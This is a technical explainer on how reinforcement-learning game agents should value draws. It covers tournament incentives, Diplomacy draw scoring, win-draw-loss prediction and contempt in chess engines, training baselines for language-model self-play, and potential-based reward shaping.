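Suppose a team would qualify 95% of the time after a win, 90% after a draw and 40% after a loss. Its draw value is 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91, even though a draw earns only a third as many league points as a win. Given the lines from the earlier example, the team would qualify 88% of the time with the safe line and 70% with the sharp one.

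If a draw guarantees qualification and a loss means elimination, the draw value is 1. The safe line then succeeds 95% of the time and the sharp one 55%. If only a win qualifies, the draw value is 0, and the safe line succeeds 10% of the time and the sharp one 45%. An agent with a fixed draw value of ½ would play the safe line in both situations and would usually be eliminated when it needed a win.

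Recent results from the UEFA Champions League, Europe's main club football competition, suggest that such incentives may affect play. In the 2024/25 season, the organisers replaced groups of four teams with a single table of 36, in which each team plays eight matches. Points stayed at 3-1-0, but Csató and Winkelmann report that the share of draws fell from an average of 23% over the previous 21 seasons to 15% in the first two seasons of the new format.

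To test whether incentives could explain the fall, Csató and Winkelmann simulated 125 seasons of each format, with 10,000 runs per season. In the old format, the top two teams in a group went through and the third moved to another competition. In the new one, the top eight go through directly and the next sixteen enter a play-off. They compared how much scoring a goal at 0-0 would raise a team's chance of reaching these places with how much conceding one would lower it.

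The new format made a win more valuable relative to a draw. About half of the change came from the new qualifying places and half from replacing the groups with a single table. This supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because two seasons include only 288 matches and the simulation measures incentives, not what the teams were thinking.

Sometimes a draw suits both teams. Csató and Winkelmann call a match collusive if both teams still have something to play for but a particular result benefits them both. They cite a study that found the new format produces more collusive matches as well as more competitive ones.

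A designer can build these situations into the objective by treating the whole tournament as one episode and rewarding only qualification. The agent must then see the standings as well as the board, and it can learn what a draw is worth in each round. This needs more training because the agent gets one reward for many games. The designer can instead calculate the value of a draw from the standings before each game and give it to the agent as an input, which requires less training.

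### Shared draws in Diplomacy

With more than two players, the designer also has to decide how to divide the value of a draw among them. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player with 18 wins outright. If nobody reaches 18, the surviving players can agree to a draw, and tournaments often stop the game after a set number of turns.

The two most common ways to score a draw, according to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), are equal shares for all survivors and *sum-of-squares* scoring. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player with C_i centres gets

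C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

Suppose three players survive with 15, 12 and 7 centres. The squares of these counts are 225, 144 and 49, which add up to 418. The table also includes shares proportional to the centres.

| Scoring | 15 centres | 12 centres | 7 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| In proportion to centres | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Sum of squares | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

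An outright win scores 1 and an opponent's outright win scores 0, so each player's share is also its draw value. A player should refuse a draw and try for an outright win if its chance of success exceeds that value. Under equal shares, the threshold is a third for both the leader and the smallest player. Sum-of-squares scoring raises it to 54% for the leader and lowers it to 12% for the smallest player, so the leader has more reason to accept a draw and the smallest player has less.

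With equal shares, a captured centre adds nothing to a player's score unless it leads to an outright win or eliminates someone. In a three-way draw, eliminating the smallest player raises each of the other two players' shares from a third to a half. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, a hobbyist's article, observes that players can improve a draw by removing players who aren't essential to it.

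Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player's share depends on every centre it captures and on how the other players' centres are divided. If the leader takes one centre from the player with 12, its share rises from 0.54 to 0.60. Taking it from the player with 7 raises the share only to 0.59. Helping to eliminate the smallest player can even lower the leader's share, which falls to 0.50 if the seven centres are divided so that the two survivors have 17 each.

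Most of the best-known Diplomacy agents use sum-of-squares scoring, but DipNet, the earliest of the neural-network agents, did not. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette et al., 2019) introduced DipNet for the version of the game without messages between players. Its reinforcement learning used the average of two rewards. One gave +1 or −1 for each supply centre gained or lost. The other gave 34 points to an outright winner or, in a draw, divided those points in proportion to centres. The combined reward therefore encouraged DipNet to collect centres throughout the game as well as at the end.

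The 2020 equilibrium-search agent used sum-of-squares scoring except in anonymous games against people, where the human host chose the scoring. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) also scores draws by sum of squares. An agent trained this way could misjudge a draw in a game where draws are shared equally. For example, with 15 centres and a 45% chance of winning outright, it would accept a draw when it should play on.

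Cicero, an agent from Meta, plays the full game of Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports Cicero's results in 40 games of an online league. Games that nobody had won outright by the end of the game year 1908 stopped there and were scored by sum of squares. Cicero averaged 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Seven identical players would average 14.3%.

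This average rewards a large share of the centres even when the player doesn't win. A player could average 25.8% by winning about a quarter of its games outright and getting nothing from the rest, or by never winning but regularly finishing as a strong survivor. *DipLLM* (2025), which describes a later agent based on a language model, reports the sum-of-squares score together with how often the agent won, had the most centres in a draw, survived or was defeated, which makes it possible to tell these two kinds of player apart.

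*Richelieu* (2024) uses a tournament system that gives an outright winner 93 points and everyone else 1. In a draw, the player with the most centres gets 37. The leader's draw value is therefore (37 − 1)/(93 − 1), or about 0.39, however large its lead. A leader with 15 centres and an even chance of winning outright should play on under this system but take the draw under sum-of-squares scoring.

Equal shares and sum of squares both divide a fixed total, so one player can gain only if others lose. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) discusses an alternative in which the game ends after a fixed number of turns and each player scores, for example, the square root of its number of centres. The total score is then higher when the centres are spread evenly. This suits a designer who wants to study cooperation, but it changes the players' goal.

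### Ranking outcomes without fixing their values

The methods so far all require a number for each ending. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, propose a version of AlphaZero that needs only a ranking of the endings. They wanted an agent that wins quickly and loses slowly, without deciding how much each extra move matters. They ranked quick wins first, then slow wins, draws, slow losses and quick losses.

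The reward for a game depends on how its outcome compares with those of recent self-play games. If a fraction f of those games ended worse for the same side, the reward is 2f − 1. An outcome better than 80% of recent games earns 0.6, and one better than 20% earns −0.6. The recent games change as the agent improves, so the same outcome can earn a different reward later.

Because the rewards keep changing, a network trained to predict them would soon be out of date. The network instead predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, along with the number of moves left if the game is won and if it is lost. For example, it might predict a 60% chance of a win in 11 plies, a 35% chance of a loss in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw. The program looks up the current reward F for each outcome and averages them:

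0.60 × F(win in 11) + 0.35 × F(loss in 14) + 0.05 × F(draw)

The designer only ranks the outcomes, but the method gives a draw a number. If a side has won W and lost L of the recent games, its reward for a draw is (L − W)/(L + W). For example, if the first player has won 80 and lost 40, a draw earns it −⅓ and the second player +⅓, which correspond to draw values of ⅓ and ⅔. The side with the advantage gets less for a draw, unlike in AlphaZero's scoring, and the two players' rewards always have the same sum.

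One weakness of pure ranking is that neighbouring outcomes get nearly equal rewards, so a draw can earn barely more than the slowest loss. Schmidt and colleagues therefore tested a variant that adds a bonus for winning. If a side has won and lost equally often, the version they tested gives about −0.25 for the slowest loss, 0 for a draw and 0.25 for the slowest win. The designer also has to choose the size of the bonus.

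The method was tested on the "opposition game", which has two kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opponent's back rank. Games that last 180 plies count as draws, but perfect play from any starting position produces a winner. After every 25 games of self-play, the agent played 18 games against a perfect opponent and scored higher for winning quickly or losing slowly.

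An agent trained on +1, 0 and −1 took a long time to stop making moves that ran out the clock in won positions. Even at the end of training, it did not hold out as long as possible when losing. An agent rewarded with the test's own scoring formula soon reached perfect play. The ranking agent moved randomly at first because it had no earlier games to compare against, but it then learned quickly and reached perfect play in a similar time. The variant with a bonus learned faster at first, then stalled for a while, delaying its wins until the game timed out.

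The comparison with the +1, 0, −1 agent is somewhat unfair, because the test counted speed and that agent's reward did not. The result still shows that ranking can teach an agent to win quickly without a hand-chosen value for speed. It provides much less evidence about draws, which occurred only when the clock ran out. Schmidt and colleagues left larger games such as Go for future work.

They also suggest that, in theory, any reward that increases from worse to better outcomes could teach optimal play. This is true if each move leads to one definite result, as under perfect play in a game without chance, but not if the opponent can make mistakes. Any draw value between 0 and 1 ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but the choice between the safe and sharp lines still changes when that value crosses 0.47.

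Ranking could be unstable in a game with many draws, because the draw value depends only on the games that someone won. Schmidt and colleagues ranked outcomes against the latest 125 games. If 119 of those were drawn, the draw value would be ⅓ with two losses and four wins, but ⅔ with four losses and two wins. If all 125 were drawn, the formula would divide zero by zero.

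## Training and playing with three outcomes

A draw value changes an agent's choices only if the agent can estimate how likely each position is to end in a draw. AlphaZero's network can't do this, because it outputs a single expected result. Draws can also slow training, because many methods learn by comparing the results of different games, and there is little to compare if nearly every game is a draw.

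### Predicting wins, draws and losses separately

Suppose one position always leads to a draw, a second leads to a win 50% of the time and a loss 50%, and a third leads to a win 25% of the time, a draw 50% and a loss 25%. If a draw is worth 0.5, all three have an expected score of 0.5. If a draw is worth 0.3, their expected scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. These new scores can't be calculated from the old expected score alone, so if the agent's network outputs only that, the designer would have to train another network for each draw value.

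A *win-draw-loss prediction* avoids this by giving separate probabilities W, D and L for the three results. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, originally also counted a draw as half a win. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, all Leela networks since July 2019 have predicted the three probabilities instead.

The usual training loss for such an output is the *cross-entropy*. For each position it is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual result. In the earlier example, ten games from a position produced three wins, six draws and a loss, an average of 0.2 on AlphaZero's scale. Predictions of 30% wins, 60% draws and 10% losses, and of 50%, 20% and 30%, both imply that average, so AlphaZero's squared error is the same for both. Their average cross-entropies over the ten games are 0.90 and 1.29, and no prediction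 has a lower average than the first.

A search still needs one number to compare moves, and it can calculate that number from the prediction:

score = W + d × D

Here d is the draw value. The search can average W and D over the continuations it explores, so the designer can change d between games without retraining.

Leela Chess Zero can print its win, draw and loss probabilities in thousandths. In its published example, an evaluation of 33 centipawns comes with 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses. If a draw is worth ½, the expected score is 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557. If a draw is worth 0.3, the expected score falls to 0.395 + 0.097, or about 0.49, but the position is still better than a certain draw, which is now worth only 0.3. The agent should play on rather than take a draw whenever a draw is worth less than 395/(395 + 281), or about 0.58.

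A position with 114 wins, 886 draws and no losses also scores 0.557 when a draw is worth ½. If a draw is worth 0.3, it scores only 0.38, so an agent that needs a win should much prefer the first position.

Two drawn games from the final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship show the same contrast. In game 53, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 on every move from move 22, while Leela's draw probability stayed below 50% until move 50 and both sides had good winning chances. In game 71, Leela predicted a draw with near certainty from early on. Stockfish's 0.0 in game 53 may well have been correct for best play, whereas Leela was forecasting results between players who make errors.

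These forecasts depend on the training games, which include some deliberately random moves. If a random blunder loses a drawn position, the earlier positions in that game get the label "loss", and the network learns to expect too few draws. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* explains that the developers have adjusted the amount of randomness and added a correction for such blunders.

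The same post describes a setting, introduced in 2020, that changes the draw value during search. The setting disappointed the developers, partly because it had little effect on which openings Leela played. One likely reason is that the network also supplies the move probabilities that determine which moves the search examines first, and those still came from games in which a draw was worth half a win.

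### Contempt

An engine's *contempt* setting changes how it scores a draw, depending on the opponent. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* describes the traditional form, which bases the score of a draw on the program's estimated superiority over its opponent. With a contempt of 50 centipawns against a weaker opponent, the engine scores a draw at −50, so it plays on in a position it evaluates at −30. Against a stronger opponent, it could score a draw at +50 and would then repeat moves for a draw even when 30 centipawns ahead.

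Leela's version, released in 2023, adjusts the predicted probabilities for the strength of the two players and can leave the draw value at ½. Strength is measured in Elo, a rating scale on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%.

A simple model shows the principle, though not Leela's exact calculation. Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, started a forum discussion of a standard way to describe a prediction with two numbers, an advantage b and a drawishness e:

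W = f(b − e), L = f(−b − e), D = 1 − W − L, where f(x) = 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400))

From Black's side, the published example has 281 wins, 324 draws and 395 losses, which corresponds to b ≈ −45 and e ≈ 119. Black's expected score is 0.443, so Black should accept a draw by repetition, which is worth 0.5. If Black is 100 Elo points stronger than White, b rises to about 55. The prediction becomes 41% wins, 32% draws and 27% losses, for an expected score of 0.571, so Black should play on.

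A designer could get the same decision by lowering Black's draw value below 0.416. That would make a draw worth less to Black, whereas with contempt, Black expects to outplay this opponent. If the estimate of the opponent is wrong, contempt makes the agent misjudge its chances even though its objective is right.

To use Leela's contempt setting, the user enters the draw probability that the network gives for the starting position, which is about 58% for the strong networks of 2023. The user also enters one side's rating, from which Leela estimates how accurately both sides will play, and the rating difference, which is the contempt value. Higher ratings make draws more likely, and the rating difference shifts probability towards the stronger side. Leela adjusts the network's predictions accordingly and uses the results in its search.

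Another option controls whether the evaluation shown to the user includes the adjustment, so Leela can choose moves with contempt but display an objective assessment. Entering a low rating does not make Leela play at that level, because the search still finds tactics that a player of that rating would miss. The network's move probabilities also stay the same and would dominate the choice of move in a short search, so the Leela Chess Zero project recommends searching at least 10,000 positions.

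Setting the right amount of contempt was hard. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* reports that a bug in the first version weakened contempt for networks that predict many draws. The rating model was designed for matches between top engines, and below 2800 it differed sharply from ordinary ratings. To simulate a player rated 2700 against one rated 2300, users had to enter 2750 and 2550. Sadler, a grandmaster, entered 2700 and 2300 for a series of videos. Given another setting he used, this produced roughly the play suited to a 2300 facing a 1950.

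Neither post gives match scores for ordinary chess. The 2023 post reports that Leela played reasonably when it started without some of its pieces, up to a rook and a knight, but poorly when it was missing a bishop.

### Games that the wrong contempt spoiled

At the 1990 world microcomputer championship in Lyon, the program Échec repeated moves against Mephisto in an almost won game. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Échec had too much respect for its opponent, scoring the repeated position at about four pawns in its own favour. With that score, it would prefer a draw to any smaller advantage.

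HIARCS made the opposite mistake against Alaric at the 2007 world rapid championship. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the game as a warning against avoiding draws by the fifty-move rule and quotes the team's account. HIARCS needed to win to finish level with the leader, Rybka, so the team raised the contempt to a full pawn, which "obviously messed things up". Trying to avoid a draw was reasonable, since one was worth very little to HIARCS. But a contempt of one pawn also makes the engine choose positions that are nearly a pawn worse than a draw, whether or not they offer any real winning chances.

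Stockfish used contempt for years, but it was later removed. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807* (2018) records a change that made contempt depend on the position. Contempt started at 18 centipawns, rose to 38 when Stockfish was more than two pawns ahead and fell to −2 when it was more than two pawns behind. In a test of 110,052 fast games, the new version won 24,614 and lost 23,938, an improvement of about two Elo points.

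In June 2021 Stockfish's developers removed the user's contempt option but kept the part of contempt that varies with the evaluation. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021), they had tried hard to make contempt work with the new neural evaluation, but "nothing really worked". Removing the option did no measurable harm in 45,168 slower games, of which 93% were draws. But such tests pit Stockfish against a nearly identical copy, so they don't measure the effect against weak opponents, where contempt should help most.

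Stockfish 16.1 later dropped the handwritten evaluation that the old contempt option had applied to. The engine does report win-draw-loss figures, a feature added in July 2020 according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*. The 2026 announcement of Stockfish 19 doesn't mention bringing contempt back, although the developers now use a Leela network to rescore all of Stockfish's training positions.

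### When a draw teaches nothing

AlphaZero can learn something from a drawn game, since its search supplies a target for every move. Language models that learn games usually have no search and learn only from the return. A common method multiplies each game's contribution by its *advantage*:

advantage = R − b

R is the return and b is the *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return. Training makes the moves in that game more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

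One simple baseline is the average return of a group of games played from the same starting point. If a group consists of eight draws, the average equals the return for a draw, and every advantage is zero. This is true whatever number the designer assigns to a draw, because the average changes with it.

Some methods also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group. With a win worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a group of one win and seven draws has an average of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the win gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each draw −0.38. In a group of one draw and seven losses, the draw gets +2.65 and each loss −0.38. Training therefore reinforces or discourages a draw depending on the baseline. This is sensible if the games in a group are comparable, because a draw is a poor result where the agent could have won and a good one where it usually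 loses.

When advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the draw value affects them only in groups that contain all three results. In a group of one win and seven draws, the win gets an advantage of +2.65 and each draw gets −0.38 for any draw value below 1. With one win, six draws and one loss, each draw gets an advantage of 0 if a draw is worth ½, but about −0.19 if it is worth 0.3. A designer who lowers the draw value may therefore see little effect if most groups contain only two kinds of result.

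### Draw rates in GameSmith

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this problem arises. Li and colleagues train language models on two-player text games with returns of +1, 0 and −1 to improve the models' general reasoning. An earlier method, SPIRAL, used tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. Li and colleagues had a language model design 26 more games, then varied the rules, board sizes and notation.

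SPIRAL uses a baseline called RAE, which keeps a running average of past returns for each version of a game and each seat (whether the model moves first or second). With hundreds of versions, a training run visits each one only a few times, so Li and colleagues designed another baseline, CRAB. It combines the average of the other games in the group with a prediction fitted to earlier results across the whole collection. The table gives the percentage of games drawn in the first 20 and last 20 of 200 training steps.

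| Model | Three fixed games, RAE | Generated games, RAE | Generated games, CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1 → 25.0 | 5.7 → 10.9 | 7.4 → 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5 → 30.7 | 4.2 → 15.2 | 4.3 → 14.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 12.7 → 29.4 | 3.4 → 10.8 | 3.6 → 11.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 9.9 → 30.7 | 3.0 → 12.5 | 2.7 → 11.1 |

The draw rate rose from 7–13% to 25–31% on the three fixed games, as one would expect of models learning not to lose at tic-tac-toe. It stayed between about 3% and 15% on the generated games. The middle column uses the same baseline as the first, so CRAB can't explain most of the difference.

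Part of the explanation is that Li and colleagues rejected games that always ended in a draw under random play, and required at least 25% of the games between two score-maximising programs to have a winner. These checks caught faults such as a negotiation game in which any trade that helped the proposer had to hurt the other player. Two sensible players would never trade, so every game would be a draw. Three of the 336 admitted variants are still nearly always drawn under random play, and one of them, in which a player loses by completing a three-by-three square, is in the training pool.

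Random play is also a weak guide to how often skilled players draw. Two players who choose squares at random in tic-tac-toe draw only about 13% of their games, while two good players always draw. Some of the generated games may end in draws just as often once a model has practised them enough.

CRAB produces a nonzero advantage even when every game in a group ends the same way. Suppose all five games in a group are drawn and earlier results predict a return of 0.2. For each game, the average return of the other four is 0. CRAB weights the prediction and this average equally here, so the baseline is 0.1 and each draw gets an advantage of −0.1. Another term then adjusts the advantage for the position before each move. Between 4% and 13% of groups had identical returns, but the training logs contained no advantages of exactly zero.

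Li and colleagues warn that a nonzero advantage may carry no signal. If every available move leads to a draw, an advantage of −0.1 lowers the probability of whichever moves the model happened to choose. Over many games these changes cancel out, leaving only noise. Li and colleagues regard the draw rate and the share of groups with identical returns as better measures of how much training data may be wasted.

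A model can still be learning when its draw rate rises. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on game variants it had not trained on, measuring the share of best-of-three series it won against another model. Self-play on the three fixed games raised that share from 26.7% to 33.5%. Self-play on the generated games, which produced far fewer draws, raised it from 39.7% to 42.5%. The model trained on generated games was stronger throughout, but mostly because it started ahead.

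### Getting more games with a winner

A designer can reduce draws by varying the games or starting positions or by changing the search, both of which change only the games the agent learns from. Changing the rules or penalising draws can also reduce draws, but it changes the objective. Extra rewards for progress during the game could distinguish one draw from another, though they may distort the objective.

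Varying the games suits Li and colleagues, who want general reasoning skills. A designer who wants a strong chess agent can vary the starting position instead. Top engine matches already use pairs of games from nearly decisive openings, according to the Leela Chess Zero project.

Such openings can also make draws informative. Suppose White wins 60% of games from an opening and draws the rest. On the +1, 0, −1 scale, White averages 0.6 and Black −0.6. With a separate baseline for each colour, a draw has an advantage of −0.6 for White and +0.6 for Black, so it discourages White's play and reinforces Black's defence. A single baseline for both colours would be 0, so a draw would have zero advantage and neither side would learn from it. The agent still needs some practice in balanced positions if it will meet them in use.

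*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes the search instead. Ordinary AlphaZero search looks for the best moves for both players. Search-contempt does the same for the player whose turn it is, but explores the opponent's replies normally only up to a fixed number of visits. After that, it keeps choosing replies in the proportions reached so far. If the limit is five and the search has tried reply A three times and reply B twice, it chooses A 60% of the time from then on, even if A turns out to lose. The search therefore models an opponent who has barely looked ahead, and it favours moves that such an opponent would find hard to answer.

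Joshi tested this with a Leela network that searched 1,000 positions per move. The network played 100 games against itself at each setting. Ordinary search with few random moves produced about one decisive game for every 20 draws. A limit of roughly five to eight visits produced about as many decisive games as draws, and a limit of one visit produced more than 2.5 decisive games per draw.

AlphaZero gets decisive training games by making more random moves, which weakens its play. Joshi tuned this method and search-contempt to give 1.38 decisive games per draw, then matched them against each other. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of about 70 Elo points. With only 100 games, the score is consistent with a lead of anywhere from about 20 to 120 points.

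In one self-play game, White pushed a pawn to reach a position that the network rated as level, at 0.004 on the +1 to −1 scale. A deeper search rated it −0.82, nearly lost. A poor move like this is useful for training because the next network can learn from a position that the current one rates so inaccurately.

Joshi suggests that a few hundred thousand such games might replace AlphaZero's 44 million. This is a projection, since Joshi did not train a network with the method. Search-contempt still needs random moves, because many games would begin identically without them.

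The better-supported result is for games in which the engine starts without its queen. With ordinary search, the engine won 35% of them against a fixed opponent when it searched 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it searched 20,000. The deeper search assumes the opponent will reply well and finds no promising way to play. With search-contempt, the win rate rose from 58% to 82%. The opponent in these games makes mistakes, as the method assumes.

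Changing the rules can remove draws directly. Of the nine chess variants in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, those with the fewest draws were the two that give pawns extra double steps, the one that forbids castling, and the one that makes stalemate a win for the side that forces it, which turns some drawn endgames into wins. A variant that lets pawns move backwards had among the most draws, apparently because retreating pawns help the defender more than the attacker. In the first human tournament of chess without castling, 89% of the games had a winner.

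In the stalemate variant, 37.2% of AlphaZero's decisive games ended in stalemate. This overstates the effect of the rule, because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate. It had no reason to prefer checkmate in this variant, but in ordinary chess the same habit would lose half a point each time. Draws also became more common in every variant when AlphaZero had longer to think, so a rule change may help less as the agent improves.

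A penalty on draws changes how much risk the agent should accept without changing the rules of the game. If both copies in self-play pay the penalty, the game is no longer zero-sum. The penalty also doesn't help when every game in a group is drawn, because it lowers each game's reward and the group average by the same amount.

Leela's developers tried an extreme version in a training run that used only Armageddon scoring, under which a draw counts as a loss for White and a win for Black. This keeps the sum constant and gives every game a winner. Leela Chess Zero reports that performance suffered because White has too little chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position. If most games would otherwise be draws, Armageddon scoring turns them into Black wins, so the results are nearly as uniform as before.

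## Material and score as training rewards

If the only reward comes at the end, it does little to help a learning agent distinguish one drawn game from another. The designer of a chess agent could add rewards for taking pieces, which happens in almost every game. Sutton and Barto (2018) advise against this in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on the subject. They write that a chess agent should be "rewarded only for actually winning", not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre. Otherwise, it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

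The advice to reward an agent "only for actually winning" concerns rewards during the game. Read literally, it would mean wins-only scoring, with all its problems, but the same page gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every unfinished position. These rewards put a draw midway between a loss and a win.

In a footnote, Sutton and Barto suggest that designers put their prior knowledge in places such as the agent's initial value function rather than the reward. A chess agent could start with value estimates that favour the side with more pieces, then correct them using the results of its games.

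### Where material enters a chess program

Most chess programs use material to estimate the value of positions during the search. A search that looks a few moves ahead usually stops in unfinished positions and needs an estimate for each, and counting the pieces is a quick way to get one. The program's objective is still the result of the game, so the designer can improve the estimate without changing the objective.

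A designer can also use material as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward given during the game to speed up learning, in addition to the reward for the result. Finally, a designer can make material the whole objective and leave out the result. In both cases material is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards as a stand-in for the result, and the agent may learn to collect pieces even when doing so makes the result worse.

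Shaping rewards are easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent gets 0.05 for each point of material it captures and no penalty for the pieces it loses. A queen exchange then earns each side 0.45, so two copies in self-play will exchange queens whether or not the exchange is good. Or suppose the agent gets 0.01 whenever one of its knights enters the centre. It can move a knight in and out for fifty moves, collect 0.25, and then push a pawn to reset the fifty-move count.

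Both tricks stop working if the agent loses the reward for an advantage when that advantage disappears. Losing a queen should subtract 0.45 from the agent's reward, and moving the knight out of the centre should subtract 0.01.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When action a takes the agent from s to s′, the shaping reward is

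F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. The agent receives F in addition to its ordinary reward.

Let the potential be 0.05 times the agent's lead in material, with γ = 1. If the lead goes from 0 to 3, then to 2, then to 9, the agent receives 0.15, −0.05 and 0.35. These add up to 0.45, which is the last potential minus the first. The same happens in a game of any length T, with or without a discount:

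[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^TΦ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If G is the return without shaping, the return with shaping is therefore

G′ = G + γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the agent's policy does not affect Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, and that the term for the last state vanishes if the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. Shaping then adds the same constant to every return from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the best. This holds even for a poor potential, such as one that rates pawns above queens, although such a potential will probably slow learning.

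Ng and colleagues also show the converse, that any other kind of added reward could make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Rewarding captures in another way may do no harm in a particular game, but the designer needs to know something about that game to be sure.

### A draw with an extra queen

Board games end, so the term for the last state does not vanish. With γ = 0.99 it keeps about 45% of its size after 80 moves, and with γ = 1 it keeps all of it.

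Suppose the agent is ahead by a queen, worth 9 points, in a blocked position. If it keeps the queen, the game will be a draw. It can instead sacrifice the queen for an attack that wins 40% of the time and otherwise draws, with material level at the end. A win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The discount factor γ is 1. The potential is again 0.05 times the material lead, and material was level at the start, so Φ(s₀) = 0.

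| Choice | Result only | Final potential left in | Final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the queen and draw | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Sacrifice the queen | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the final potential left in, the agent keeps its queen and draws, although the sacrifice is worth 0.40 and the draw nothing.

The remedy in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) is to set the potential of every terminal state to 0. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s), where s is the position before the final move. An agent with an extra queen therefore loses the 0.45 it collected for that queen whether it draws or gives checkmate, but with checkmate it also gets 1 for the win. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the remedy still works when episodes end at different times and in different states, as they do in board games.

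This step is easy to miss because code that applies the formula to the final board looks correct. Without it, the agent would still prefer checkmate with an extra queen, worth 1.45, to a draw with one, worth 0.45. The error appears when the agent must give up material to get a better result.

The error also affects defence. A player in trouble can sometimes save the game by giving up the queen for stalemate or perpetual check. With the final potential left in, a draw a queen down returns −0.45. The agent therefore prefers a line that loses 40% of the time and otherwise draws with level material, which returns −0.40 on average. A smaller coefficient makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't remove them. With a coefficient of 0.05, a draw with a lead of more than 20 points also returns more than a win with level material.

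The Diplomacy agent DipNet, for example, received +1 for each supply centre it gained and −1 for each it lost. Without a discount, these rewards add up to the number of centres at the end minus the number at the start. No later reward subtracts the final count, so the centres count towards DipNet's return whatever the result of the game.

### Shaping at a move limit

When a program truncates a game, the right potential for the last position depends on how the agent computes its training target. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say that the potential must also be 0 when an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, because shaping normally subtracts each potential on the following move and a stopped episode has none.

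This is right if the agent simply adds up its rewards until the limit. Suppose the program stops a game with the agent a rook ahead and scores it as a draw. A rook is worth 5 points, so the position's potential is 0.25. If the program leaves that potential in, the game returns 0.25 instead of 0, and the agent learns that waiting for the limit is a good choice when it is a rook ahead.

An agent that bootstraps needs different treatment, because its estimates already allow for the potential. By the time it reaches a position, it has been paid for the material there, so with shaping its estimate should be

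V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

In the rook endgame that was worth 0.9 without shaping, the estimate with shaping is 0.65. If the agent was a rook ahead both before and after the last move, the shaping reward is 0 and the target is 0.65, which is correct. Setting the last potential to 0 would subtract the rook's 0.25 a second time and lower the target to 0.40.

In general, the potential should be 0 when the target includes no estimate of future rewards. This is the case at checkmate, at a draw under the rules, and at a move limit that is part of the task. When the program truncates a game and bootstraps, it should use the ordinary potential.

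### What safe shaping cannot do for draws

Correct shaping with a final potential of 0 shifts the return of every game from the same starting position by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). A method that compares only total returns therefore still gets no training signal from a group of eight draws that start there, however differently the games went.

Shaping can help a method that updates its estimates after every move. When the agent loses its queen for nothing, it immediately receives a shaping reward of −0.45 instead of having to wait forty moves for the result. Müller and Kudenko cite a proof that such shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates and then training on the original rewards. This is very close to what Sutton and Barto recommend in their footnote, so the textbook's advice conflicts with the theorem less than it seems to.

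Even an excellent potential can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid. The potential was each square's true value under the best policy. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 training steps. With 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, and with 0.01 it quickly learned the task and became reliable.

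Discounting adds a smaller complication. If γ is 0.99, an agent that stays a queen ahead gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45, or about −0.0045, on each quiet move. The reward is still negative if the agent improves its position by up to about 9 centipawns. These penalties cancel over the whole game, but they can mislead an agent early in training.

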